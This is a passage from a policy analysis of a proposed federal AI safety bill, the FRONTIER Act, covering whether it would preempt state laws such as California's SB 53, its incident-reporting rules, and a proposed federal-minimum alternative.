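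The clause also protects companies that the act does not regulate. It covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duty to publish a framework falls only on large frontier developers. For example, SB 53 requires a framework from a company that has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, yearly revenue of $600 million and $900 million in AI spending over the past three years. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company spent less than $1 billion, and California might no longer be able to require one. The federal test would also cover some companies that California's does not, such as one that had spent $1.2 billion on AI but had only $60 million in revenue.

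The federal text is stronger than the state laws on incident reporting. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which the state laws arguably did not.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the override would start at once, although the market for federal auditors would take years to develop. Even the safety frameworks would not be due for a year. If the act passed in March 2027 and did override existing laws, Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, might never happen. The group also objects that the override has no end date. At the December panel, Fiefia criticized the bill for a three-year override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but that limit comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's override is permanent, so his objection should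 apply to it even more strongly.

### The proposal for a federal minimum

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Congress could adopt such rules without overriding the states by setting a minimum and letting them go further. Trahan's November 19 revision takes this approach. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also require more incident reports, along with disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

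A minimum standard would protect stricter state laws but would not give Schruers the single set of rules he wants. Courts would also have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report any loss of control, and a state gave them 72 hours but covered only incidents that injured someone. The state's deadline would be stricter but its definition narrower, so a judge could reasonably decide either way. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by telling courts to compare each duty separately or by listing the state laws that remain in force.

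By early December, no committee had voted on the FRONTIER Act. States may well act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, who will join Utah's senate in January, plans to reintroduce his bill.
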